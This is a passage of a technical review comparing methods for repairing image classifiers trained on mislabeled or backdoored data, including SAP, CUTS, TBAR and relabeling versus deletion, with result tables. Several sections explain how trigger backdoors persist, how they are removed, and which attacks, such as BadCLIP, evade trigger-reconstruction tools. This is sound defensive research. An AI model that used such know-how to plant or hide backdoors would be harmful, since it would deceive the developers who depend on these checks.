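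### SAP's results on artificial and natural errors

The next table shows test accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet-18 trained with 25% wrong labels. In the "similar classes" rows, the wrong labels are for related classes, such as "dog" for a cat. Kodge and colleagues used 5,000 correctly labeled examples for fine-tuning, and 1,000 correctly labeled and 200 mislabeled examples for SCRUB. For SAP, they used only the noisy training set.

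| Data and noise | No repair | SAP | Fine-tuning | SCRUB | Clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 79.5 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 83.8 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 79.8 | 86.3 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes | 86.4 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 54.8 | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 57.8 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

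SAP recovered about half of the lost accuracy in the first two rows and about a quarter in the others. It may do less well on similar classes because a cat labeled "dog" produces activations that clean cats and dogs also produce, so the projection has little to remove. SCRUB matched SAP when it had five times as many examples, but tuning it required searching about 675 combinations of settings, compared with 16 values of s for SAP.

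The gains on naturally noisy data were smaller. On Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing pictures with many wrong labels, SAP raised accuracy from 67.5% to 69.6% with a ResNet-50 and from 69.1% to 71.4% with a Vision Transformer. On Mini-WebVision, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 64.7%, only slightly more than the variation between the three runs. SAP also adds less when the original training resisted label noise. On CIFAR-10, SAP gained 0.9 points instead of 6 when applied after the best such training method.

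The developer doesn't need clean validation data to choose s. Kodge and colleagues chose it by measuring accuracy on held-out data that also contained wrong labels. This should work with symmetric noise, because a more accurate model still agrees with more of the noisy labels on average. The method is less safe when the errors are systematic.

The low-loss examples are a poor substitute for ordinary clean data. When Kodge and colleagues fine-tuned the model on them, accuracy fell sharply, probably because the easiest pictures don't represent the rest. SAP avoids this problem by using only the activations from the low-loss examples.

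SAP's way of choosing trusted examples would probably fail with a backdoor. Pictures with the trigger patch tend to have a low loss, so many of them would enter the trusted set, and SAP would then preserve the directions that carry the trigger. Kodge and colleagues tested SAP only on wrong labels.

### How CUTS works

CUTS needs none of the original training data. Mozafari and colleagues start from the idea that a model trained on partly bad data has learned two tasks, the intended one and the corruption. The repair has four steps:

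1. Collect pictures of the same general kind as the training data and corrupt them in the suspected way. This is the proxy set.
2. Fine-tune the faulty model θ on the proxy set, which makes the corruption worse. Call the result θ_proxy.
3. Take the difference τ = θ_proxy − θ.
4. Subtract a scaled copy: θ_new = θ − cτ.

In the running example, the developer would paste the white patch onto new pictures, label them all "airplane" and train the model on them. For symmetric noise, the developer would assign random labels. Mozafari and colleagues do this twice with the same pictures and average the two differences, so the result depends less on chance.

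A difference such as τ is called a task vector. Researchers had already found that adding one to a pretrained model can give it a skill and that subtracting one can partly remove it. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) did this with CLIP, an image network pretrained on pictures and their captions. Subtracting the vectors for eight tasks, one at a time, cut average accuracy on the subtracted task from 48.4% to 24.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%.

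### Setting the scale without clean data

The corruption remains if c is too small, and the model loses useful knowledge if c is too large. CUTS tries values from 0.05 to 4 in steps of 0.05 and uses only the proxy set to choose among them.

For a trigger, it uses the smallest c at which the model gives the attacker's label to at most 1% of the proxy pictures. The developer has to leave real airplanes out of the proxy set, because otherwise the model could reach 1% only by misclassifying those airplanes.

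Label noise has no target class to watch, so CUTS measures how well the model groups the pictures. For each value of c, it does the following:

1. Compute the model's last hidden layer for each proxy picture, ignoring the imitated labels.
2. Find the picture's nearest neighbors in that layer. With 1,000 pictures and ten classes, the method uses 50 neighbors.
3. Calculate the share of neighbors that the model assigns to the same class as the picture, and average this share over all pictures.
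4. Subtract a penalty for missing classes. With ten classes, each class to which the model assigns fewer than 51 pictures costs 0.1.

CUTS keeps the value of c with the highest score. Label noise makes the groups less distinct, so a successful repair should raise the average share. Without the penalty, a model that assigned every picture to one class would get a perfect score.

The score measures consistency, so a model that always mistakes cats for dogs and dogs for cats could score as well as a correct one. The penalty also depends on the proxy set having a reasonable number of pictures from every class. This was easy to ensure with CIFAR-10, but pictures collected from a service in use may be spread very unevenly across classes.

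### Results on wrong labels

Mozafari and colleagues set aside 2% of the training data for the proxy set and corrupted the rest separately. The next table gives test accuracy (%) for CLIP models that they fine-tuned on noisy labels until the models fit nearly all of them. "Correct labels" means fine-tuning on the same pictures as CUTS but with their true labels. SAP also used these pictures because the setting rules out selecting low-loss training examples.

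| Data and noise | No repair | CUTS | Correct labels | SAP | Clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 93.5 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 76.2 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 85.0 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 22.7 | 80.9 | 90.8 | 26.3 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 83.1 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 72.5 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 89.8 |
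| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 24.9 | 64.9 | 74.3 | 28.5 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 60.5 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 61.5 | 89.4 |

Without using any correct labels, CUTS closed an average of 69% of the accuracy gap to clean training over all 19 tests, compared with 65% for fine-tuning on correct labels. Tests with small gaps have a large effect on these averages. On CIFAR-100 with 10% noise, the gap was only two points, so when fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, this counted as −55%. Fine-tuning had the higher average accuracy, 91.2% to 89.7%, mainly because it did better at high noise rates.

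SAP closed only 27% of the gap. Mozafari and colleagues suspect that it relies on the low-loss training examples, which were not available here. If so, a few clean pictures from elsewhere are not enough for SAP to work well.

Enlarging the proxy set from 2% to 10% of the data changed the recovered share by less than three percentage points, although the task vector became two to three times as long and the best c fell.

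The type of pretraining mattered much more. In tests at 40% noise, DINOv3, another strong pretrained image model, recovered 74% of the gap on average. A Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet recovered only 29%, and small networks trained from random starting parameters recovered 27%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, CUTS raised the accuracy of a randomly initialized ResNet-18 from 60.0% to 65.8%, compared with 87.4% for clean training. At 80% noise, accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19.5%. The other methods also recovered much less on these networks.

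Mozafari and colleagues didn't know how the label errors in Clothing1M had arisen, so they gave 1,000 pictures random labels. Using these, CUTS raised the accuracy of a DINOv3 model from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on the correct labels for those pictures instead raised it to 71.6%. A developer who can pay for 1,000 correct labels should probably fine-tune on them rather than use CUTS.

### Results on triggers

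Fine-tuning on clean pictures with correct labels left the backdoor's attack success rate at or near 100% in almost every test, while CUTS reduced it to about 2% or less. The next table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures after CUTS and Potion. Both methods used the proxy set as their only bad examples, and both brought the attack success rate below 2% in every case shown.

| Model and data | Poisoned share | No repair | CUTS | Potion |
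|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 98.6 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 98.5 | 97.6 | 10.4 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 2% | 90.6 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 20% | 90.4 | 82.1 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-18 from random start, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 90.3 | 69.2 | 85.9 |
| ResNet-18 from random start, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 89.2 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| ResNet-18 from random start, CIFAR-100 | 2% | 69.7 | 58.8 | 67.5 |
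| ResNet-18 from random start, CIFAR-100 | 20% | 66.6 | 60.1 | 64.4 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that CUTS outperforms Potion with every kind of model. It does on average, but Potion did better in seven of nine tests on the randomly initialized ResNet-18. CUTS has the better average there only because Potion failed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when 10% or 20% of the data was poisoned.

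The comparison also puts Potion at a disadvantage. Potion normally stops when the share of bad labels falls to a fifth of its original value, but here it had to continue until the share was below 1%. Few attackers could poison a fifth of the training data. When 2% of the data was poisoned, the two methods were about equally good on CLIP, and Potion was clearly better on the small network.

### Do clean learning and corruption add up?

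CUTS rests on the assumption that training moved the parameters by the sum of two separate vectors:

θ = θ_start + τ_clean + τ_bad

If that is right and τ points in the same direction as τ_bad, the subtraction removes the corruption and leaves the rest alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give the standard account of when such edits work. They call a model "weight disentangled" if adding one task's vector doesn't change its outputs on another task's inputs. To measure departures from this, they compare models with one vector added and with both:

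error(c₁, c₂) = Pr[f(x; θ₀ + c₁τ₁) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂)] for inputs x of task 1, plus the same probability with the tasks exchanged

Here f(x; θ) is the predicted class and θ₀ denotes the pretrained parameters. In CLIP, the error was small near θ₀ and grew when c₁ and c₂ exceeded 1.

The definition of weight disentanglement requires tasks whose inputs don't overlap. A backdoor fits this requirement because a picture either has the patch or doesn't, but label noise doesn't fit because the same kinds of pictures have both correct and wrong labels. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a model is disentangled if it uses specialized features for each task. Mislabeled and correctly labeled pictures of cats presumably share most of their features, so this result gives no reason to expect disentanglement for label noise either.

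Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested the assumption directly for triggers. Their method, TBAR, is almost the same as CUTS. They fine-tuned a backdoored CLIP model on 2,000 triggered pictures and subtracted the resulting change in weights. Across three triggers and three datasets, this removed about 98% or more of the attack's success and kept about 95% to 99% of the accuracy. The disentanglement error was also low over a wide range of scales.

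That error is low partly because Abdelraheem and colleagues defined the clean vector as whatever remained after subtracting the trigger vector. Agreement on clean pictures therefore mostly repeats the finding that the repair preserves accuracy. Agreement on triggered pictures is stronger evidence, because it means that adding the trigger vector to the original pretrained model also gives it the backdoor.

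The vectors also transferred between models. A vector from a model trained on ImageNet cut the same patch's success rate from 99.9% to 0.02% in a CIFAR-100 model. It even worked on a model in which the patch led to a different class, cutting the success rate from 91.2% to 1.0%. The vector must therefore affect how the model responds to the patch in general.

The evidence for label noise is mixed. Mozafari and colleagues compared the directions of vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two proxy vectors made with different random labels had a positive cosine, so they partly share a direction that doesn't depend on the particular wrong labels. Subtracting a random vector of the same length did not repair the models.

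But the proxy vectors were almost at right angles to the total movement of the parameters during training, θ − θ_start. If that movement were the sum of a corruption vector and a clean vector of equal length, at right angles to each other, the cosine between the corruption vector and the total would be about 0.7. The measured cosine was near zero, so either the corruption made up a tiny part of the movement or the proxy vector is not the corruption vector. The first explanation seems unlikely for models that had memorized labels that were 40% wrong.

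CUTS may work on label noise for a different reason. The average loss over all possible labels is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability, so training on random labels makes it less certain. Reversing that change makes the model favor the class it already preferred more strongly, which would tighten blurred groups without undoing any particular memorized error. Also, the proxy labels in the experiments were always wrong, and pushing a model away from all the wrong classes moves it toward the right one. Consistent with this, the proxy vectors pointed partly against the direction of fine-tuning on correct labels, with a cosine of about −0.1 for symmetric noise and as low as −0.45 for asymmetric noise.

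For triggers, the proxy vector and the direction of fine-tuning on clean pictures were nearly at right angles. This fits Pawelczyk and colleagues' explanation of why clean data can't remove a poison. It is weak evidence by itself, though, because unrelated vectors in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

The dependence on pretraining is well supported. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the vectors of eight tasks to a pretrained CLIP model, it averaged 71.4% accuracy. A randomly initialized network of the same design, given its own eight vectors, averaged only 5.5%, about the level of guessing. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) notes that it is still unclear whether every kind of pretraining produces the property. CUTS's weak results on the ImageNet-pretrained network suggest that some kinds produce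 less of it than others.

### What the developer must know instead

| Method | Data needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | The noisy training set, or examples known to be clean | That the model fits correct labels more easily than wrong ones |
| CUTS, symmetric noise | New pictures without labels | That the errors are roughly random |
| CUTS, asymmetric noise | New pictures of the affected classes | Which classes were confused, and in which direction |
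| CUTS, trigger | New pictures without labels | The trigger and the attacker's class |

SAP suits a developer who trained the model, still has the data and suspects scattered labeling mistakes. This situation is common, since anyone who collects labels cheaply can expect some errors. SAP needs a model that has not yet memorized all the mistakes, because a model that fits every label perfectly has a low loss on wrong labels as well as correct ones.

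For symmetric noise, the developer can make a proxy set from almost any suitable pictures. But real errors are rarely symmetric. In the scanned documents that Larson and Leach checked, most of the pages wrongly labeled "letter" were memos. A developer who learns this from a sample could reproduce the error in a proxy set, but would need to know which new pages are memos to label them "letter". Someone who knows that can instead fine-tune the model on the correct labels, which did slightly better than CUTS in both tests with 40% asymmetric noise shown above. Not needing correct labels is therefore an advantage only for random errors and triggers.

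A developer may know the trigger from an incident report, a security test or a few patched pictures. They can then easily find the attacker's class by adding the patch to ordinary pictures and checking the model's predictions. An invisible trigger is harder to test this way, because a person can't copy a faint pattern from one suspicious picture.

Software can sometimes reconstruct a trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues combined TBAR with DECREE, a program that searches for a small pattern that makes the model represent all pictures in nearly the same way, and used this pattern in place of the real trigger. The real attack kept weakening after the reconstructed trigger stopped working, so they increased the scale for about ten more steps, stopping early if accuracy on clean pictures fell below a set limit. On a smaller CLIP model, the attack success rate fell below 1% for all three standard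 triggers, though accuracy fell by as much as six points. On a larger model, the patch still worked 15% of the time. DECREE couldn't detect a fourth attack, BadCLIP, whose patch the attacker optimizes for CLIP, so the method couldn't be used without the real trigger. With the real trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues cut BadCLIP's success on the larger model from nearly 100% to 0.14%. The main difficulty was finding the trigger, as it also is with language models.

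RELOAD, a method by Newatia and colleagues, can also run after the developer has deleted the bad examples, but only if someone identified them first. A company that bought the model without its training data can't use RELOAD.

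## Relabeling or deleting the identified mislabeled examples

A developer who finds a picture of a cat labeled "dog" can delete it from the training data or keep it with a different label. This choice determines how much the repaired model can learn from each known error, which matters most when the developer has found only a few of the errors in the data.

### Four treatments

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label y of a known bad example. The developer can do one of four things:

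1. Delete the example and train on the retain set.
2. Assign a random label and train on the example as usual.
3. Push the model away from the wrong label by making p(y) smaller.
4. Assign the correct label and train on the example as usual.

Deleting a mislabeled example gives the model no information about the picture. A random label is usually false, since nine of the ten classes are wrong. Pushing the model away from the wrong label uses only the fact that the label is wrong, which the developer already knows. Correcting the label requires someone to look at the picture and name what is in it.

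*Learning to Unlearn* (Cha, Cho et al., 2023) writes the last two treatments as losses to minimize. The loss is log p(y) for pushing the model away from the wrong label y, and −log p(y*) for assigning a chosen label y*. Because log p(y) has no lower limit, gradient ascent can ruin a model. A common alternative is −log(1 − p(y)), which falls from 2.3 when p(y) is 0.9 to about 0.01 when p(y) is 0.01. It levels off near zero once the model gives the wrong label little probability.

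Cha and colleagues assume that the developer no longer has the retain set, so they add two safeguards against damage to the rest of the model. For the first, they alter each forget set picture slightly until the model assigns it to some other, randomly chosen class, and then train the repaired model to keep giving that answer. The altered pictures contain features of many classes and stand in for the missing data. The second safeguard is a penalty

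Σ (1 − Ωᵢ)(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the old value of a parameter and Ωᵢ is its importance for the forget set, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It holds in place the parameters that matter little for the forget set. The method was meant for privacy, where Cha and colleagues want the model to misclassify the deleted pictures, but the loss for assigning a chosen label suits correction too.

### Ten labels and one number

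We can compare the treatments on a model with a single parameter θ, fitted to ten labels that should all be 1. Seven are correct and three are wrongly 0. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the best fit is the average label, 0.7. The next table gives θ after a complete refit under each treatment. Random labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and pushing away means reversing the sign of the loss on the known errors.

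| Errors found | Delete | Random label (average) | Push away | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.778 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 1.167 | 0.9 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1 |

Deleting one identified error leaves seven 1s among nine labels (78%), while relabeling it gives eight among ten (80%). This small advantage disappears once the developer has found every error, because both methods then leave only 1s. Assigning random labels to the errors is worse even then, since some of the random labels can be wrong.

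Pushing away comes closest to the truth when one error is known, because the reversed label cancels one of the two undiscovered errors. With two or three known errors, it overshoots. A developer who doesn't know α, the share of errors that have been identified, can't tell whether the repaired model undershoots or overshoots the truth.

### Replacing an example without retraining

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, extend influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example, to replacing one. Let Z be the bad examples and Z̃ their corrected versions. The update is

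θ_new = θ − H⁻¹(Σ ∇ℓ(z̃) − Σ ∇ℓ(z))

The first sum runs over Z̃ and the second over Z. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss on the original data. If Z̃ is empty, the first sum is zero and the formula describes deletion.

In the example with ten labels, each label contributes 1 to H, so H = 10. The gradient for a label y is θ − y, which is 0.7 for a wrong 0 and −0.3 for a corrected 1. The formula gives

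- for deletion, 0.7 + 0.7/10 = 0.77
- for relabeling, 0.7 − (−0.3 − 0.7)/10 = 0.8

The formula is exact for relabeling but slightly off for deletion. Deleting one label lowers the curvature from 10 to 9, but the formula still divides by 10. Relabeling leaves the number of examples unchanged, and with a squared loss the curvature doesn't depend on the labels. The error in deletion grows with the forget set. When all three mislabeled examples are known, the correct answer is 1, and the formula gives 0.91 for deletion and exactly 1 for relabeling. In a neural network, both results are approximations.

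H is too large to compute for most networks, so Warnecke and colleagues also offer a first-order version that replaces H⁻¹ with a step size λ:

θ_new = θ − λ(Σ ∇ℓ(z̃) − Σ ∇ℓ(z))

The developer now has to choose the step size λ. In the example, 0.1 gives the right answer, 0.01 gives 0.71 and 0.5 gives 1.2.

For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, changing a label from "dog" to "cat" changes the loss by log p(dog) − log p(cat). Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, leaving the model's raw score for "dog" minus its raw score for "cat". The step therefore raises the "cat" score relative to the "dog" score and doesn't directly involve the other eight classes.

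### Correct labels for flipped pictures

Warnecke and colleagues tested both updates on CIFAR-10 with a network of 1.8 million parameters. They flipped labels between pairs of classes, such as "cat" and "truck", which lowered accuracy from 87% by an average of ten points. They then supplied the correct label for every flipped picture, in batches of 512, and changed only the network's last, fully connected layers.

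With 2,500 flipped labels, both updates brought accuracy close to the original level, as did one epoch of ordinary training on the corrected data. With 10,000 flipped labels, none of the three could undo enough of the damage. Flipping a fifth of the labels is too large a change for the formulas, which estimate the effect of small changes from the gradients at the old parameters.

The first-order update and fine-tuning each took about ten seconds, the second-order update took 20.8 seconds, and retraining took over 15 minutes. A developer who has the correct labels and the training data therefore gains little from the update formulas in this case.

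Subtracting the old example mattered more in another of their experiments. They inserted a sentence containing a telephone number into *Alice in Wonderland* many times, then trained a small language model on the text, and the model memorized the number. After they replaced the digits with ordinary words and fine-tuned the model on the corrected text, the number was still easy to extract in many runs. Both updates removed it. Fine-tuning only trains the model on the replacement, while the updates also push the model away from what it had memorized.

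The same paper shows why exact unlearning works poorly for scattered labeling errors. If a developer trains separate models on 20 slices of the data, about 150 randomly placed errors are enough to affect every slice, so all 20 models need retraining. In the flipped-label test, this approach was the slowest and its combined model was the least accurate.

### When a whole group has the wrong label

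Deletion works in the ten-label example because seven correct labels of the same kind remain. Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, tested a case where none remain. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they labeled every crossed seven (one with a bar through its stem) as a "2". A model trained on this data misclassified every crossed seven in testing.

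They then trained new models from scratch, knowing all the errors, and treated the crossed sevens in different ways. They also built a method for repairing the faulty model without its training data, and ran it with all the crossed sevens or with only 3% of them. The table gives percent accuracy on crossed sevens. "Untrained outputs" means training the model to copy a network with random parameters, which is close to assigning random labels.

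| Treatment | Trained from scratch | Repair, all errors known | Repair, 3% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 74.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Untrained outputs | 19.0 | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| Push away from "2" | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Correct label | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even when every bad example was known and deleted and the model was fully retrained, it still got a quarter of the crossed sevens wrong. The loss depends only on the model's answers to pictures in the training data. Once all crossed sevens are gone, two models can fit the remaining digits equally well and disagree about a crossed seven. The new model's answer depends on how it happens to extend what it learned from plain sevens, and on details such as the learning rate. When Yoon and colleagues followed such models during training, the predictions for the missing group often swung from one digit to another. The swings were larger for models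 that had never seen a nine, which resembles both a four and a seven.

Scattered errors don't have this problem. If 50 random cats are labeled "dog", deleting them leaves thousands of correctly labeled cats, which determine how the model classifies the 50. The effect of deletion depends on whether the retain set still contains correct examples that resemble the deleted ones.

Training the model away from the label "2" worked as well as training it on the correct label, and it needs no annotation. A crossed seven looks like an ordinary seven except for the bar, so once "2" is ruled out, "7" is the obvious alternative. An unusual animal that resembles several classes would be a harder test.

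### Reaching the other 97%

The repair with 3% of the errors bears directly on the unidentified ones. It has three steps:

1. Train a second network to generate pictures that the faulty model classifies confidently. Some of the generated pictures must also produce about the same activations, on average, as the known crossed sevens.
2. Sort the generated pictures. Those that lie very close to a known crossed seven in the model's last hidden layer count as bad, and the rest stand in for the retain set.
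3. Relabel the bad group according to the chosen treatment and fine-tune the model on all the generated pictures.

The second step generates many artificial errors from a few known ones, so the repair extends to similar pictures beyond the listed examples. With none of the three constraints on the generated pictures, the correct-label version classified 0.3% of the crossed sevens correctly. Requiring the pictures to imitate the known errors was enough alone to raise this to 98.1%, and the other two constraints mainly restored accuracy on the remaining digits.

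The deletion version of the repair did far worse than retraining, even though Yoon and colleagues first trained the model briefly on random labels to break the old association. The original model classified crossed sevens as "2" with high confidence, and training on the images left after filtering did little to correct this. Approximate deletion can therefore leave the errors on a mislabeled group almost unchanged, and overall accuracy wouldn't reveal them, because accuracy on the other digits stayed at about 99%.

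Extending the list of known mislabeled examples is easy in this case because the errors form one visible group and all have the same wrong label. Random mislabels have no common look, so generating more pictures like the known ones would not help find the others.

### Correcting examples and keeping them

Relabeling the known mislabeled examples and keeping them in the training data reduces the share of wrong labels faster than deleting them. In the benchmark test where 2,500 of the 5,000 cats are labeled "dog", deleting a fraction α of the errors leaves (1 − α)/(2 − α) of the remaining cats mislabeled, while relabeling that fraction leaves (1 − α)/2.

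| α | Wrong after deletion | Wrong after relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 10% |

The difference is negligible when few errors are known and becomes useful from about half.

For a backdoor, the effect of a correction depends on whether the developer fixes only the label or also removes the patch. A patched truck relabeled "truck" contradicts the rule that a patch means "airplane", whereas deleting the example doesn't add any evidence against the rule. If the developer also removes the patch, the example becomes an ordinary truck and has no bearing on the rule. If the patches stay, "truck" becomes the more common label among patched trucks once α passes 0.5. Retraining after deletion had no effect on the benchmark backdoor until α was about 0.8, so relabeling might work at a lower α, but the experiments below don't test this directly.

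Newatia and colleagues use the term "corrective unlearning with replacement" for unlearning in which the identified examples are corrected. For a backdoor, this means replacing each identified image with a version that lacks the trigger. They corrected the identified examples in the benchmark corruptions, returned them to the retain set, and ran RELOAD, which resets some of a model's parameters and then fine-tunes it.

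RELOAD's first step follows the gradient on the original data minus the gradient on the retain set. If the retain set includes the corrected examples, this difference is the gradient on the mislabeled examples minus the gradient on their corrected versions, so the step is the same as Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update.

Newatia and colleagues give exact figures only for retain accuracy. The table shows its change in percentage points, averaged over ten values of α.

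| Corruption | RELOAD, deleted | RELOAD, corrected | Retraining, deleted | Retraining, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 patched | −8.14 | −7.92 | +1.25 | +1.31 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 patched | −13.22 | −73.20 | +0.71 | +0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 swapped | −1.14 | −3.02 | +0.95 | +0.31 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 swapped | −4.93 | −26.35 | +1.13 | +1.03 |

The repair lowered the accuracy of the model for the patched CIFAR-100 data by 73.2 points, from 74.2% to 1%, which is no better than guessing among 100 classes. The same happened with 100 and with 1,000 patched pictures. The corrected examples can't be the cause, because retraining on the same data worked normally. The repair itself probably failed, perhaps because the learning rate was badly chosen or too many parameters were reset. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks parameters without training, also fell to the level of guessing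 in three of the six CIFAR-100 tests with replacement.

Retraining gave almost the same retain accuracy whether the mislabeled examples were deleted or corrected. This is expected, since retain accuracy covers only inputs outside the affected domain and the corrected examples are at most a tenth of the data. The experiments therefore give little reason to avoid correct labels, but they don't measure precisely how much correct labels help.

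### Five methods on four kinds of noise

*Forget or Fine-tune?* (August 2026) is the broadest comparison of treatments for wrong labels, covering deletion, random labels and pushing away. None of its methods uses correct labels, so it doesn't settle whether correcting the labels works better than deleting the examples.

Three of the five methods are fine-tuning, gradient ascent and random labeling, which here also trains on the retain set. The fourth, SalUn, first measures how strongly the loss on the forget set depends on each parameter. It then restricts the forgetting update to parameters for which

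|∂L_f / ∂θᵢ|

is large. *Forget or Fine-tune?* describes that update as gradient ascent but also counts SalUn among the relabeling methods. Newatia and colleagues write that it works best with random labels, which fits the second description and the similar scores of SalUn and random labeling in the results.

The fifth method, MUNBa, treats forgetting and retaining as two sides in a negotiation. At each step, it looks for a direction that improves both, using John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains. For example, MUNBa chooses a step that improves each by 1 unit over a step that improves forgetting by 4 and retention by 0.1, because the second product is only 0.4. This keeps the forgetting gradient from dominating the update, as it does in plain gradient ascent.

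The tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on noisy labels. Each method was then given ten epochs and a forget set containing all the planted errors. The settings were the same for every kind of noise. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Data and noise | Fine-tuning | Random labeling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 92.1 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
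| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 87.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 76.8 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% instance-dependent | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 36.5 | 32.1 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% instance-dependent | 61.4 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% instance-dependent | 62.6 | 63.9 | 63.4 |

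Gradient ascent did worst on all these kinds of noise. The other methods often had similar results. Under asymmetric noise, retraining raised accuracy from 89.4% to 93.3%, and plain fine-tuning achieved nearly nine tenths of that gain.

Random labeling did worse than fine-tuning when 80% of the labels were wrong. The forget set then held 40,000 images and the retain set 10,000, so random labeling trained mostly on meaningless labels. MUNBa's one clear success was at this noise level, where it reached 79.7% on CIFAR-10.

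### Random labels and errors that depend on the picture

Random labeling and SalUn came closest to retraining under instance-dependent noise. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, random labeling was within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10, making it about 13 times faster. The paper's summary reports a speedup of roughly twenty times, which is the ratio of retraining's 200 epochs to random labeling's ten. The actual speedup was smaller because random labeling trains on all the images, while retraining uses only the half with correct labels.

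The proposed explanation is that instance-dependent noise builds systematic mistakes into the model, which random labels break up better than fine-tuning does. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation, since random labeling beat fine-tuning by 1.3 to 3.7 points under instance-dependent noise and by about one point under symmetric noise at rates of 20% and 50%. On CIFAR-10, though, the advantage was about the same for both kinds of noise and never much above one point. Three runs are also few for such comparisons, given that the retrained models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points at 40% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10.

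Random labels can help even when they are false, partly because they are inconsistent. If the model has learned to call blurred deer "horse", the random labels for those deer are spread over ten classes, so no single class gains much. The correctly labeled deer in the retain set then have the most influence on how the model classifies blurred deer. Random labeling therefore acts like a forceful deletion, and it depends just as much on having similar correct examples in the retain set. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment with crossed sevens, the retain set had no such examples, and the model trained on random outputs got only 19% of the crossed sevens right.

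The results were similar on the naturally mislabeled food pictures of Food-101N, with the dataset's own list of suspected errors as the forget set.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 71.30 | n/a |
| Gradient ascent | 71.19 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.84 | 36 |
| Random labeling | 73.10 | 41 |
| SalUn | 72.86 | 45 |
| MUNBa | 72.75 | 91 |
| Retraining | 74.19 | 422 |

Random labeling recovered 62% of the gain from retraining. The four better methods differ by only 0.35 points, and each figure comes from one run, so their order is weak evidence of which is best.

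The paper's test of partial lists, in which accuracy rose with the share of errors found, did not include random labeling.

### Pictures without a correct label

Examples with open-set noise can't be relabeled correctly because they belong to none of the dataset's classes. *Forget or Fine-tune?* simulated this noise by replacing some CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images and giving them random CIFAR-10 labels. In some settings, some of the remaining CIFAR-10 images also had symmetric label errors.

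| Wrong labels / outside pictures | No repair | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Random labeling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 30% | 95.11 | 93.77 | 93.31 | 90.46 | 91.86 |
| 0% / 60% | 95.11 | 90.98 | 93.16 | 88.37 | 90.57 |
| 30% / 30% | 89.34 | 75.64 | 81.45 | 89.20 | 89.32 |

Every repair in the table lowered accuracy. In the first two rows, gradient ascent did best, with 95.03% at 30% noise, because its very low learning rate hardly changed the model. The outside pictures seem to do little harm because their labels are random and don't favor any class. They may even help, since a network can learn about edges and textures from any photograph. Random labeling is pointless here because it replaces one random label with another and makes the model memorize the new one.

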